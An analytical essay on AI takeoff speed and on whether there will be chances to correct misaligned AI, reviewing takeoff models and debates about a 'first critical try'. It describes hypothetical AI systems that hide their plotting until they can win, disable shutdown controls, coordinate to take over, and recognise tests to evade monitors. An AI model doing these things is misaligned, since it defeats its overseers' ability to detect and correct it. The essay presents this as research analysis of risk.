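Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether AI capabilities would grow gradually or abruptly in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky argued that a single project could go from unimpressive to more powerful than the rest of the world combined, perhaps within weeks. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans developed science and industry. He also argued that people can't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI could rewrite its own code and then use the improved version to rewrite it again.

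Hanson replied that most innovation comes from many small improvements, which spread between competitors through trade, copying and staff who change jobs. A team that tried to invent everything itself would fall behind teams that bought what they needed. Hanson did expect very fast growth at some point, since farming and then industry had each sharply raised the growth rate, and he thought an economy of copied human minds might double in weeks or months. But he expected a large part of the economy to speed up together. The disagreement was less about speed than about whether one group would get far ahead of everyone else.

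Deep learning has not clearly vindicated either Hanson or Yudkowsky. Companies built language models through many modest improvements and enormous amounts of human text, and several rivals have stayed close together, which fits Hanson's account better. But one model can now do a wide range of tasks, as Yudkowsky's picture of general intelligence suggests. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson, and he took this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than his confident predictions.

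### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

In a 2018 essay, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for a slow takeoff, which is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He predicted that it would. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown over such a period. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore still be an upheaval, and he thought it meant AI would transform the world sooner than it would in a fast takeoff.

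Christiano argued that before anyone builds a very capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. Thousands of people are trying to make AI useful, and an AI almost as good would be worth almost as much, so they would build and sell it. By the time the most dangerous systems arrived, weaker ones would already have changed the economy and alarmed many people. Christiano thought the jump from chimpanzees to humans was a poor guide to AI progress because evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or build factories, and a trait can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for it.

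Yudkowsky responded in September 2021, in written comments on the essay and then in a conversation with Christiano. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that it would have nearly as much impact, since a system with 95% of the design might have far less than 10% of the impact. He argued that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none was a working aircraft that flew at a fifth of its speed. Similarly, no earlier company had most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in Go performance.

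He also argued that small gains in ability can cause large changes in behaviour. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is plotting has a reason to wait, since its operators might notice the rest, but once it can hide everything, it has a reason to act. He doubted that weaker systems would show up much in economic statistics, because regulators and other obstacles slow the use of new technology. In his main scenario, the world economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone.

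Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who commented on the discussions, suggested the terms "the edge" for the point where an AI's improvement runs away and "the fall" for what follows. Yudkowsky added "a slide" for earlier progress that might lead to the edge. He was confident about the fall only for systems well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and said he was less sure where the edge was below that level.

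Christiano's test measures economic output, but much of the dispute is about capability. Suppose AI improves smoothly inside a few companies over two years, and the rest of the economy is too slow to adopt it. Output would barely change, so his prediction would fail the test even though capability had never jumped. But the public would have seen little of the improvement, so most of the safety benefit he expected from gradual growth would be missing too.

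### Would AI stop near the human level?

Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2023 that an AI able to do science at all would quickly become far better at it than people. He set the threshold at "STEM-level AGI", a system that can match skilled humans across the work of a hard science.

Bensinger gives several reasons to expect that AI will not stay near human level. Nothing suggests that humans are close to the limit of intelligence, and narrow programs have often quickly surpassed the human range. AlphaGo and its successors went from losing to the weakest professionals to being unbeatable in about a year. People can barely multiply two modest numbers in their heads, whereas an AI could keep thousands of mathematical structures in mind at once. Evolution never selected our ancestors for scientific ability, but engineers can optimise an AI for it. Training a model also takes far more computation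 than running it, so a company that can train one has enough computing power to run many copies. Bensinger thinks any one of these advantages might be enough, and that AI would stay near human level only if all of them failed.

These reasons show that AI could eventually go far beyond people, but they are weaker evidence about how long that would take. Computers have had near-perfect arithmetic and memory for decades without becoming scientists. An AI may use its advantages to excel at some tasks long before it can do the hardest parts of research, so those advantages may already be in use by the time it counts as a scientist. Its further progress would then depend on how fast its weakest skills improved. Greenblatt's figures for AlphaZero also suggest that moving through the upper human range can take a great deal of extra computation.

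### Davidson's compute-based model of 2023

Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify these arguments. His 2023 model defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. In the model, capability depends on effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by gains from better algorithms.

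The model depends heavily on two numbers. One is how much training computation AGI would need with 2020 algorithms, for which Davidson's median was 10³⁶ operations. The other is the gap in effective compute between 20% automation and full automation, which he guessed was 10,000-fold. Developers would cross that gap in nearly six years if effective compute grew fivefold each year, or in two years if it grew a hundredfold each year. Davidson thought growth would probably be faster than fivefold and could reach a hundredfold, partly because AI would help with the research. In his simulations, that help shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

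Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson put the chance that takeoff lasts less than a year at about 25%, less than three years at 50% and less than ten years at 80%. With a median requirement of 10³¹ operations, the chance of a takeoff under a year rose to 40%. He expected superintelligence within another year. None of these outcomes requires a discontinuity, and Davidson put the chance of a takeoff under a year at about 15% even if progress stayed continuous.

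The main objection is to the 10,000-fold gap, since nobody knows how much harder full automation is. Human brains have roughly three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Making a language model three times larger takes about ten times as much training computation, so by this comparison the gap might be only tenfold. But AI is unusually strong at some tasks and weak at others, and it might automate a fifth of the economy with methods that never lead to automating the rest.

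With its original settings, Davidson's model predicted AGI in 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than he assumed, and that updated versions of his model give median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### An explosion in software alone

Davidson later moved to Forethought, a research organisation that has studied whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress without new chips. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers what happens once AI can do all of the research at an AI company, if the hardware stays fixed. "Software" covers everything else, including algorithms, training methods and data.

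Their key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Software counts as doubled when the improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but the previous doubling has also doubled the effective number of AI researchers, so it takes the same time. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below.

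In the formula behind their examples, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, takes about four and a half years when *r* is 0.7, ten months when it is 1, just over six months when it is 1.2 and about three and a half months when it is 1.9. Small differences in *r* therefore change the timing a lot, and researchers can't yet measure *r* precisely.

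Eth and Davidson draw on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after training, so Eth and Davidson adjust them upward to a rough guess of 1 to 4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites later work by Ho and Whitfill with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. This evidence makes an intelligence explosion plausible, but it comes from a period when human researchers had more computing power every year.

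Even a process that slows over time could be fast at first. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson consider this rate roughly comparable to the overall pace of AI progress when they wrote, but the improvement would start from systems that could already replace human researchers.

A software intelligence explosion would eventually stop, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden modelled how far one might go. One of them accepts, in a comment on the paper, that the distance to the limits is far more uncertain than their simulations assumed, and that using a wider range of distances would make very dramatic explosions more probable.

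### Limits on experiments

The most serious objection to a software-only explosion is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips. If a million AI researchers have to wait for the same data centre, adding another million may achieve little.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments. If it is close to zero, extra researchers add little unless they also have more chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ from data on AI companies using two models. In the baseline model, researchers and computing power are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion could happen. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading systems and gives a σ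 close to zero, in which case more research labour alone might not be enough to cause an explosion.

The answer depends on whether experiments must get larger as the largest models do to remain useful. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a researcher could train a model as large as GPT-3 on a laptop, a data centre could run far more experiments of that size than it can now. This helps less if small models no longer reveal how large ones behave. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence as mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the largest models.

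*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes three possible bottlenecks other than chips: shortages of human labour, of training data, and of computing power for training or running the AI. Human labour matters when AI can do most but not all research tasks. If people must do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes at most ten times faster, however many AI systems there are.

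*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models an intelligence explosion using two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let a company run more copies of its AI researchers on the same chips, while capability gains let AI take over tasks that only people could do before. As long as some tasks still need people, each extra copy helps less, so capability gains matter for keeping growth going. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it can't show that an explosion would continue despite them.

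### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published a simulation model in December 2025 that includes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the first stage, AI takes over all of a company's coding. In the second, it matches the company's best researcher at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, it improves itself until it is superintelligent. In the model, an AI is superintelligent when its lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional.

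Once experiments use all the available chips, faster coding no longer helps, but a researcher with better research taste can still learn more from each experiment. Improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. With the project's median settings it doesn't, and if taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the model behind *AI 2027*.

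A growing supply of chips also drives progress, so a fast takeoff doesn't depend on research taste alone. With co-author Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of full coding automation, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

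The first version estimated the date of full coding automation from AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR, which produced the time-horizon data, objected in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing a single parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. The median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

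The project then found a measure it trusted more. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo estimated current uplift at 2, assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and put full automation at an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months. If current uplift were only 1.2, reaching 20 would take almost a year longer. Estimates of current uplift vary even more widely. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low, while Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4.

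That update also corrected the earlier model's assumption that a company could benefit from new algorithms without spending time training a new AI that used them. Including the training time made very fast takeoffs less likely. The authors admit they may have missed similar delays, and one of them allows for this by giving a quarter of his simulations a minimum takeoff length of six months. In 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that, at that stage, disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameters. The correction for training time supports that view and is a good reason not to treat the 38% as a measured probability.

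### How much physical technology would change

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks these disagreements explain much of why people who agree on when AGI will arrive still differ about risk. Many people who doubt that AI is an existential threat now expect AGI within ten years or less. Cotra suspects they expect it to change little.

Cotra proposes measuring progress in physical technology. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On a classic fast-takeoff view, little happens for some months while AI improves its own software. The resulting superintelligence then develops centuries' worth of technology within months or even days. On what Cotra calls a slow view, AI also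 has to automate factories and chip production before runaway progress can begin, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics think AI would speed science up only modestly, or just keep it from slowing down.

In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Cotra said that economists tend to point to the last 150 years. Growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year even as electricity, cars and computers arrived, so they expect AI to keep growth going rather than multiply it. People who expect an acceleration look further back. Growth may have been about 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and it rose because larger populations found more ideas, which let farmers feed still more people. If AI and robots could do everything needed to make more AI and robots, the same loop might start again without waiting for children to grow up. But estimates of ancient growth are very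 uncertain, and nobody has tested the loop without human workers.

According to Wiblin's summary, Cotra finds a strong link between how dangerous people think AI is and how much they think it will accelerate research. This impression comes from years of conversations and doesn't show which belief comes first, since someone already worried about AI may find stories of rapid progress easier to believe. But a clear reason for the link is that an AI trying to defeat humanity would find it much easier with weapons a century ahead of ours. Physical technology is also a better measure of this danger than world output because, as a commenter on the interview notes, GDP values things at market prices and can miss a huge increase in something that has become almost free.

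### Warning, power and time to react

A faster takeoff leaves less time between the first clear signs of danger and the arrival of systems that people can't control. The signs may also be hard to read. In the worked case above, progress slowed for years before it accelerated, and if self-amplifying growth doesn't start at a fixed capability level, people can't tell from a high benchmark score when it starts. Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal results every three months, along with the share of code changes that AI both wrote and reviewed. Outsiders could then see how much of the research AI was doing before the companies released anything.

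Smooth growth in capability also doesn't guarantee smooth growth in harm. Davidson suggested in 2023 that people would limit AI's influence while they controlled where it was used, but misaligned systems could escape those limits all at once when they realised they were able to. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became capable of disempowering humanity. In that case the world would have had much less experience with powerful AI than Christiano expects.

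A fast takeoff makes a decisive strategic advantage more likely because it turns a small lead into a large one. Suppose two companies have fully automated research, one is three months ahead of the other, and each takes a month to double the quality of its software for the first time. If *r* is 0.7, the leader's software is about twice as good as its rival's after ten months. If *r* is 1.9, the leader improves its software a thousandfold within three and a half months, before its rival has completed one doubling. This assumes the rival can't copy or steal the improvements, an assumption Hanson objected to in 2008.

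The lead could then carry over into physical technology. A six-month lead in AI would become a five-year lead in technology if AI made research ten times faster, and a 100-year lead if it made research 200 times faster. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company. If growth also required AI to automate chip design, factories and the rest of industry, many countries and companies would take part, and power would be more evenly spread.

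Institutions have the least room to adjust. If *r* were 1.2, a regulator who inspected the leading systems once a year could miss the whole thousandfold improvement. Eth and Davidson warn that rules based on the number of chips would also stop working, because the danger would grow while the hardware stayed the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that capabilities could speed up relative to safety research, discussion inside the company and society's understanding of what is happening. Cotra told Wiblin that the window before everything changes might last 12 months, two years or six years.

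People could lengthen that window by deliberately slowing down. Eth and Davidson compare this to Covid, when governments imposed restrictions as cases rose and lifted them as cases fell. As a result, each infected person infected about one other for long periods. Policy might hold AI growth steady in the same way, but governments had daily case counts to guide them, and AI companies do not yet publish comparable data about their own research.

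## Arguments about how many chances there are to correct mistakes

Slowing AI development reduces the risk only if people can use the extra time to find and fix dangerous faults. Some researchers think there will be no second chance to fix the faults that matter most. Their argument concerns the first critical try, which is the first time people put an AI in a position where it could take over if it chose to. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky wrote that most of the danger comes from having to get the important things right on that try.

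### The argument for a single chance

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same idea in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which describes a gap between "Before" and "After". Taken together, the two works argue roughly as follows:

1. Developers will eventually build an AI that could kill or disempower everyone if it tried.
2. From then on, people are safe only if the AI doesn't try.
3. Until then, developers can learn only from weaker systems, because a test on a system that could take over would itself be the critical try.
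4. Strong systems and their circumstances differ from weak ones in many ways, so some methods that worked before will fail.
5. Nobody could repair such a failure afterwards.
6. With today's methods and understanding, at least one fatal failure is almost certain.

The first five steps describe a dangerous moment but not how likely people are to survive it. The near certainty comes from the sixth, which depends on other arguments, such as the claim that training gives AI systems goals that nobody chose or can read. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that people could overcome every difficulty on his list if they had a hundred years and could keep retrying.

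The fourth step is easiest to see with an AI that understands its own situation. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, points out that lending someone ten dollars can't show whether they are safe with a billion, because a thief would sensibly repay the ten. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) adds that many problems with superintelligence don't show up at all in systems too weak to be dangerous. Developers get today's models to behave by trying something, watching it fail and trying again, which works only while they can survive the failures.

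Yudkowsky's other comparisons come from engineering. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers knew the relevant physics almost perfectly, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness in a vacuum. NASA could repair its Viking 1 lander by sending software updates, and the lander worked on Mars for six years. In 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another. An AI's developers can likewise retrain it or switch it off, but only while those controls still work, and an AI with bad goals would have a reason to disable them.

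According to Adler's review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares controlling a superintelligence to the hardest space missions and argues that it would be harder. One reason for pessimism is that a superintelligence might try to deceive the people testing it, which a space probe doesn't do. But the comparison understates how much testing AI developers can do. NASA could build only one Mars Observer, whereas a company can run thousands of copies of a model through as many situations as it can invent.

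### What makes a try critical

Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, examined the argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He notes that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who drank a deadly poison couldn't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly fine. Knowing that a failure would be permanent helps us judge how bad it would be, but not how likely it is.

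People sometimes succeed at very difficult things the first time, such as landing on the Moon, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith concludes that much of the worry is about whether developers can find such conditions for AI, which is a separate question from whether they get only one chance.

Carlsmith also asks whether AI ever has to be in a position to take over. The answer depends on how many AI systems a takeover would require and whether they would have to cooperate.

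| Carlsmith's name for the position | What would be enough for a takeover | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries | Keep the rest of the world strong relative to every single AI |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to try together | Stop them from communicating unobserved, and rely less on AIs to restrain other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at about the same time without any agreement | Very hard, since blocking communication isn't enough |
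| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately over a long period | Notice and contain each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people could prevent any single AI from being able to take over, and should try to. But they would probably rely on AI systems to defend computer networks and watch other AI systems, and those systems could together become strong enough to overpower everyone. Preventing coordination between them might work for AI that is only somewhat superhuman. It wouldn't help if a war or a natural disaster gave many systems a reason to seize power at once, or if one system's rebellion encouraged others to join. But if two attempts to seize power came six months apart, people might have dealt with the first before the second began.

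Yudkowsky objects that a plan to set AI systems against each other must itself work the first time. He also expects superintelligent systems to be good at bargaining, so they could find a deal that suits all of them better than protecting humans would. The bargaining objection applies more strongly to later superintelligences than to the early systems Carlsmith hopes to keep apart.

Carlsmith adds that an AI's chance of success can fall anywhere between zero and one. A series of systems might each have somewhat better odds than the last, so people may not know which of them was the first critical try, and getting past it would still leave later ones. If each new generation carried a 3% chance of catastrophe, the total risk over ten generations would be about 26%. If the chance started at 3% and halved each time, the total would be about 6%. To keep the total low, success with one generation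 therefore has to make the next one safer, for instance because the earlier generation helps with the safety work.

### The exchange over the book

The philosopher William MacAskill made this possibility central to his 2025 review of the book. He thought the book skipped the crucial period between AI of roughly human ability and strong superintelligence, when people could use vast amounts of AI labour to make the next systems safe. In the process he described, humans would first control or align an AI slightly below their own level. They and that AI would then align a slightly better one, and so on, so unaided humans would never have to align a superintelligence.

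MacAskill expects that period to be short but not extremely short. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates, though he gives a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger intelligence explosion. Even on his best guess, a six-month correction round would have to keep up with 18 to 30 months of progress at current rates. He has put the risk of an AI takeover at 1% to 10%, depending on the definition.

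In a published reply, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked readers to imagine a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. The general's loyalty while he has ten soldiers is little evidence of what he will do with ten thousand, however slowly the army grows. Bensinger also pointed out that in the book's story of catastrophe, AI stalls at around human level for a while, so the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He doubted that early AI systems could do the safety work, because he thought a system too weak to notice that its goals conflict with ours is probably also too weak to solve alignment.

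That last point is less certain than the analogy of the general suggests. Finding a method that makes AI safe is a different task from reflecting on one's own goals, so a model might become good at the first before it does much of the second. But nobody has shown that models will develop in that order.

Bensinger said that MIRI regards current safety research as insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill replied that this made the book's confidence harder to defend. If the question is whether enough of the work will carry over, he asked, how can anyone be so sure that all of it will fall short, including work done with AI help and in extra time that people had deliberately secured? Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in Asterisk (*More Was Possible*), made a similar objection in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review. She agreed that the chance of everyone dying might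 be unacceptably high and that gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety. But she said the book makes the much stronger claim that current techniques will necessarily fail, and that its argument for this is flawed.

Greenblatt and his Redwood Research colleague Buck Shlegeris had already raised timing with MIRI staff in a discussion of *The Problem*. A MIRI contributor asked whether three years with AI near human level would change the conclusion. One of the Redwood researchers answered that it would cut the chance of a takeover by about a factor of three. During those years everyone would know how important AI was, and researchers could study misbehaviour in capable systems and use the systems themselves for research and defence. The contributor replied that people who rely on such a period are too confident about what it will be like, and that their plans for using it would tend to fail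 together. Greenblatt has since estimated the risk for different amounts of lead time.

Yudkowsky argued that even gradual growth has a last step. If a city is raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down, the citizens will have to apply what they learned from a small dragon to a large one without a rehearsal. He said this holds whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners. Shlegeris agreed that some risk was unavoidable but not that failure was probable. He observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia too, so anyone predicting failure has to say which differences between the two situations would make the methods fail.

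### How time and hidden faults affect the risk

Much of this disagreement is about how much developers can learn from earlier systems. *Irretrievability* says that they can learn something, but probably not enough. In comments on the essay, a researcher who appears to be Greenblatt says the real dispute is about how much of the learning will transfer, and that the essay doesn't settle it. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees in the comments, and argues that any forecast of catastrophe will be substantially worse if it ignores the preparation people can do with weaker AI.

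A simple formula separates two parts of the dispute. Let *p* be the chance that an AI has a fault that would be catastrophic if left alone, and *c* the chance that one correction round fixes it. There is time for *n* rounds, and a share *q* of such faults are of a kind that no round can reveal in time. Then:

risk = *p*[*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*)ⁿ]

The *q* inside the brackets stands for hidden faults, which survive every round. The rest is the share of faults that developers could have found but failed to fix in all *n* attempts. The table uses illustrative values of *p* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5, which are not anyone's estimates.

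| Correction rounds | Risk if 10% of faults are hidden | Risk if 50% are hidden | Risk if 90% are hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 22% | 30% | 38% |
| 2 | 13% | 25% | 37% |
| 6 | 4.6% | 20% | 36% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 20% | 36% |

The number of rounds is the length of the window divided by the length of a round. If a round takes six months, a three-year window allows six and a one-year window allows two. A commenter on *Irretrievability* makes the same point about asteroids. With enough warning, people could send a mission to deflect one, see whether it worked and send another, but with less warning they would get one attempt or none.

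If 10% of faults are hidden, six rounds reduce the risk from 40% to 4.6%, so it matters a great deal whether takeoff lasts three years or three weeks. If 90% are hidden, the same six rounds reduce it only to 36%. This helps explain how Bensinger and MacAskill could disagree about the value of a slow takeoff even if they agreed on how long it would last. Bensinger compared it to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one, while MacAskill thought it was most of the reason for hope.

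Extra time could also change *q*. Researchers might use it to develop better tools for examining a model's internal workings, which would let them find faults they could not have seen before. Another commenter on the essay puts much of their remaining hope in such tools because they could turn a fatal failure into an ordinary one.

### Which faults would stay hidden

Shlegeris thinks the number of chances to correct mistakes depends on when AI systems start wanting to take over and when they become able to. If they want to long before they can, weak systems will plot badly, and researchers can catch them and test remedies. If they become very capable long before they want to take over, people will have capable assistants that aren't plotting. The worst case is that both happen at once. Shlegeris sees no strong reason to expect that, since individual humans are clever enough to plot against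 each other but not to overpower humanity.

This is a good argument that developers will see some dangerous motives early, but a remedy that works on a weak AI that plots could still fail on a strong one. In a hypothetical example Yudkowsky gave in the same discussion, 24 things change between the last AI whose failure people could survive and the first whose failure they couldn't. Researchers notice early signs of 12 of them, and predict six more and deliberately create them in the laboratory. The last six surprise them, a third of their solutions fail as a result, and everyone dies.

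Shlegeris saw no reason why so many things would change at once if progress were gradual. Another participant objected that losing a third of the solutions needn't be fatal. That depends on how many of the solutions have to work. If three safeguards each have an independent two-thirds chance of working, the chance of survival is about 30% if all three are needed and about 96% if any one is enough.

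Developers have good reason to build safeguards of the second kind, and Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes several ways to catch and correct misaligned early AGI. But an AI that wants to avoid detection could defeat several monitors in the same way, for example by recognizing when it is being tested. The 96% figure would then be far too optimistic.

Trying to correct faults can also make them harder to see. MIRI warns that developers who use training to reject systems whose thoughts look dangerous may drive those thoughts "underground". The formula above leaves out this possibility by treating failed repairs as harmless. If each round instead has a 50% chance of fixing a visible fault, a 10% chance of hiding it permanently and a 40% chance of leaving it unchanged, six rounds bring the risk to about 10% rather than 4.6%. Further rounds would hardly lower it. A developer that sees fewer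 faults after each round can't tell from that alone how many it has fixed and how many it has hidden.

### Chances to correct that nobody uses

The argument that gradual growth makes AI safer assumes that people will act on what they find. A commenter on Carlsmith's post thinks the most likely early failure starts with increases in AI capability that leave less room for meaningful human control. AI systems could later gain the power to take over as a result. In the commenter's view, the process becomes critical because people will probably be unable or unwilling to stop it once it starts.

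Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which smaller harms, such as AI-driven manipulation or surveillance, build up until a shock causes a collapse. This could happen even if people had a good remedy for each harm, because they might not use it in time.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control without a collapse. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so people can bargain, strike or refuse to cooperate. If AI gradually fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Businesses run mainly by AI could then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to protect themselves through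 politics. The loss of control could be permanent even if no AI planned it.

Competition makes this hard to correct. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that slows automation may fall behind its rivals. Everyone could see where this was heading and still have a good reason to automate further. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to what happens in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less accountable to them as a result. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so strong institutions may be able to keep a government accountable even when it depends less on its citizens economically. However, every oil state has still needed human soldiers and officials, so the comparison can't show what would happen if a government needed nobody.

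AI systems could also help people correct mistakes. If everyone had an honest and capable AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them negotiate an agreement to stop the loss. This would make gradual disempowerment less likely to go unnoticed, but the advice would be useful only while people still had the power to act on it.

In the illustration above, a society that had six chances to correct a problem but acted on only two would face a risk of 13%, the same as a society that had only two chances. Institutions also take longer to correct than models. If developers can retrain a model in three months but it takes five years to pass and enforce a law, then in ten years the model can be corrected 40 times and the law twice.

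### When a warning shot would lead to action

A warning shot is a visible but survivable AI failure that could prompt a correction. Many hopes about gradual growth depend on such failures, because they might persuade governments and companies to make sacrifices that they wouldn't make in response to an argument alone.

A warning shot requires an AI that is dangerous enough to cause alarm but weak enough to fail. As commenters on *Irretrievability* point out, an AI that attempts a takeover may get only one try, since its developers would probably shut it down or retrain it if it failed. A patient AI would therefore wait until it was likely to win. Warnings are more likely to come from systems that are reckless or incompetent, or that expect to be replaced soon and so have little to lose by trying. If developers respond by removing only the systems that act too early, the remaining systems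 could include some that are waiting for a better chance.

People would also have to understand the warning. According to MIRI, the first systems to cross a dangerous threshold, such as plotting to deceive their testers, are usually bad at it, which leads some observers to decide that the behaviour is harmless. But AI systems improve every few months, so the clumsiness may not last. It means researchers have found the problem while they can still study it.

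Even a warning that experts understand may not lead to a repair. Before the Second World War, French war games suggested that Germany might attack through the Ardennes forest, where French defences were thin, but the high command disregarded the warning. A commenter on *Irretrievability* describes a closer parallel at Chernobyl, without giving a source. By this account, at least two people had independently calculated how that type of reactor could explode and had reported it in classified documents. The authorities considered the technical solution too expensive for such a risk, so they told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions instead. But the control room didn't display the figure that the operators needed to follow those instructions.

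Bensinger expects AI companies likewise to respond to each mishap with the easiest patch that works for the moment and then continue until the next one. This is often reasonable for a small failure in ordinary software, but it would be a poor response to a failure that showed the company's whole method of controlling its models was unreliable, because the right correction might then be to stop building stronger models.

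Whether that happens depends partly on who sees the failure and what they can do about it. A company can withdraw its own model but can't stop its competitors, and a single government can't stop developers in other countries. Another commenter on *Irretrievability* suggests pausing at about the level of AGI, when mistakes might be serious enough to serve as warnings without being fatal. The commenter adds that this would require people everywhere, including in China, to be willing and able to pause, and a correct judgement of how much harm systems at that level could do.

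A failure that kills people, has an obvious cause and would be cheap to prevent is much more likely to lead to action than laboratory evidence that a model has been hiding its aims, though the laboratory evidence may be the more important warning. Bensinger asked people who hope future AI will help to say in advance which result would convince them that their plan wasn't working, how early they would expect to see it, and how long governments would then have to respond. If companies and governments answered those questions before a failure, they could agree on a response before any of them knew whose model would have to be switched off.

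## Probability models of AI catastrophe

Claims about architecture, speed and correction are easier to compare when people attach probabilities to them. Forecasters usually list the steps that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, estimate how likely each step is if all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that developers build AGI by 2050, a 40% chance that it is misaligned if they do, and a 50% chance that nobody stops it in time if it is. The chance of catastrophe along this path is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. This calculation works only if each estimate after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Without assuming that anyone builds AGI, the chance that a misaligned AGI exists by 2050 is 20% on these estimates. Multiplying that 20% by the chance of AGI would count the chance of AGI twice.

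### Carlsmith's six premises

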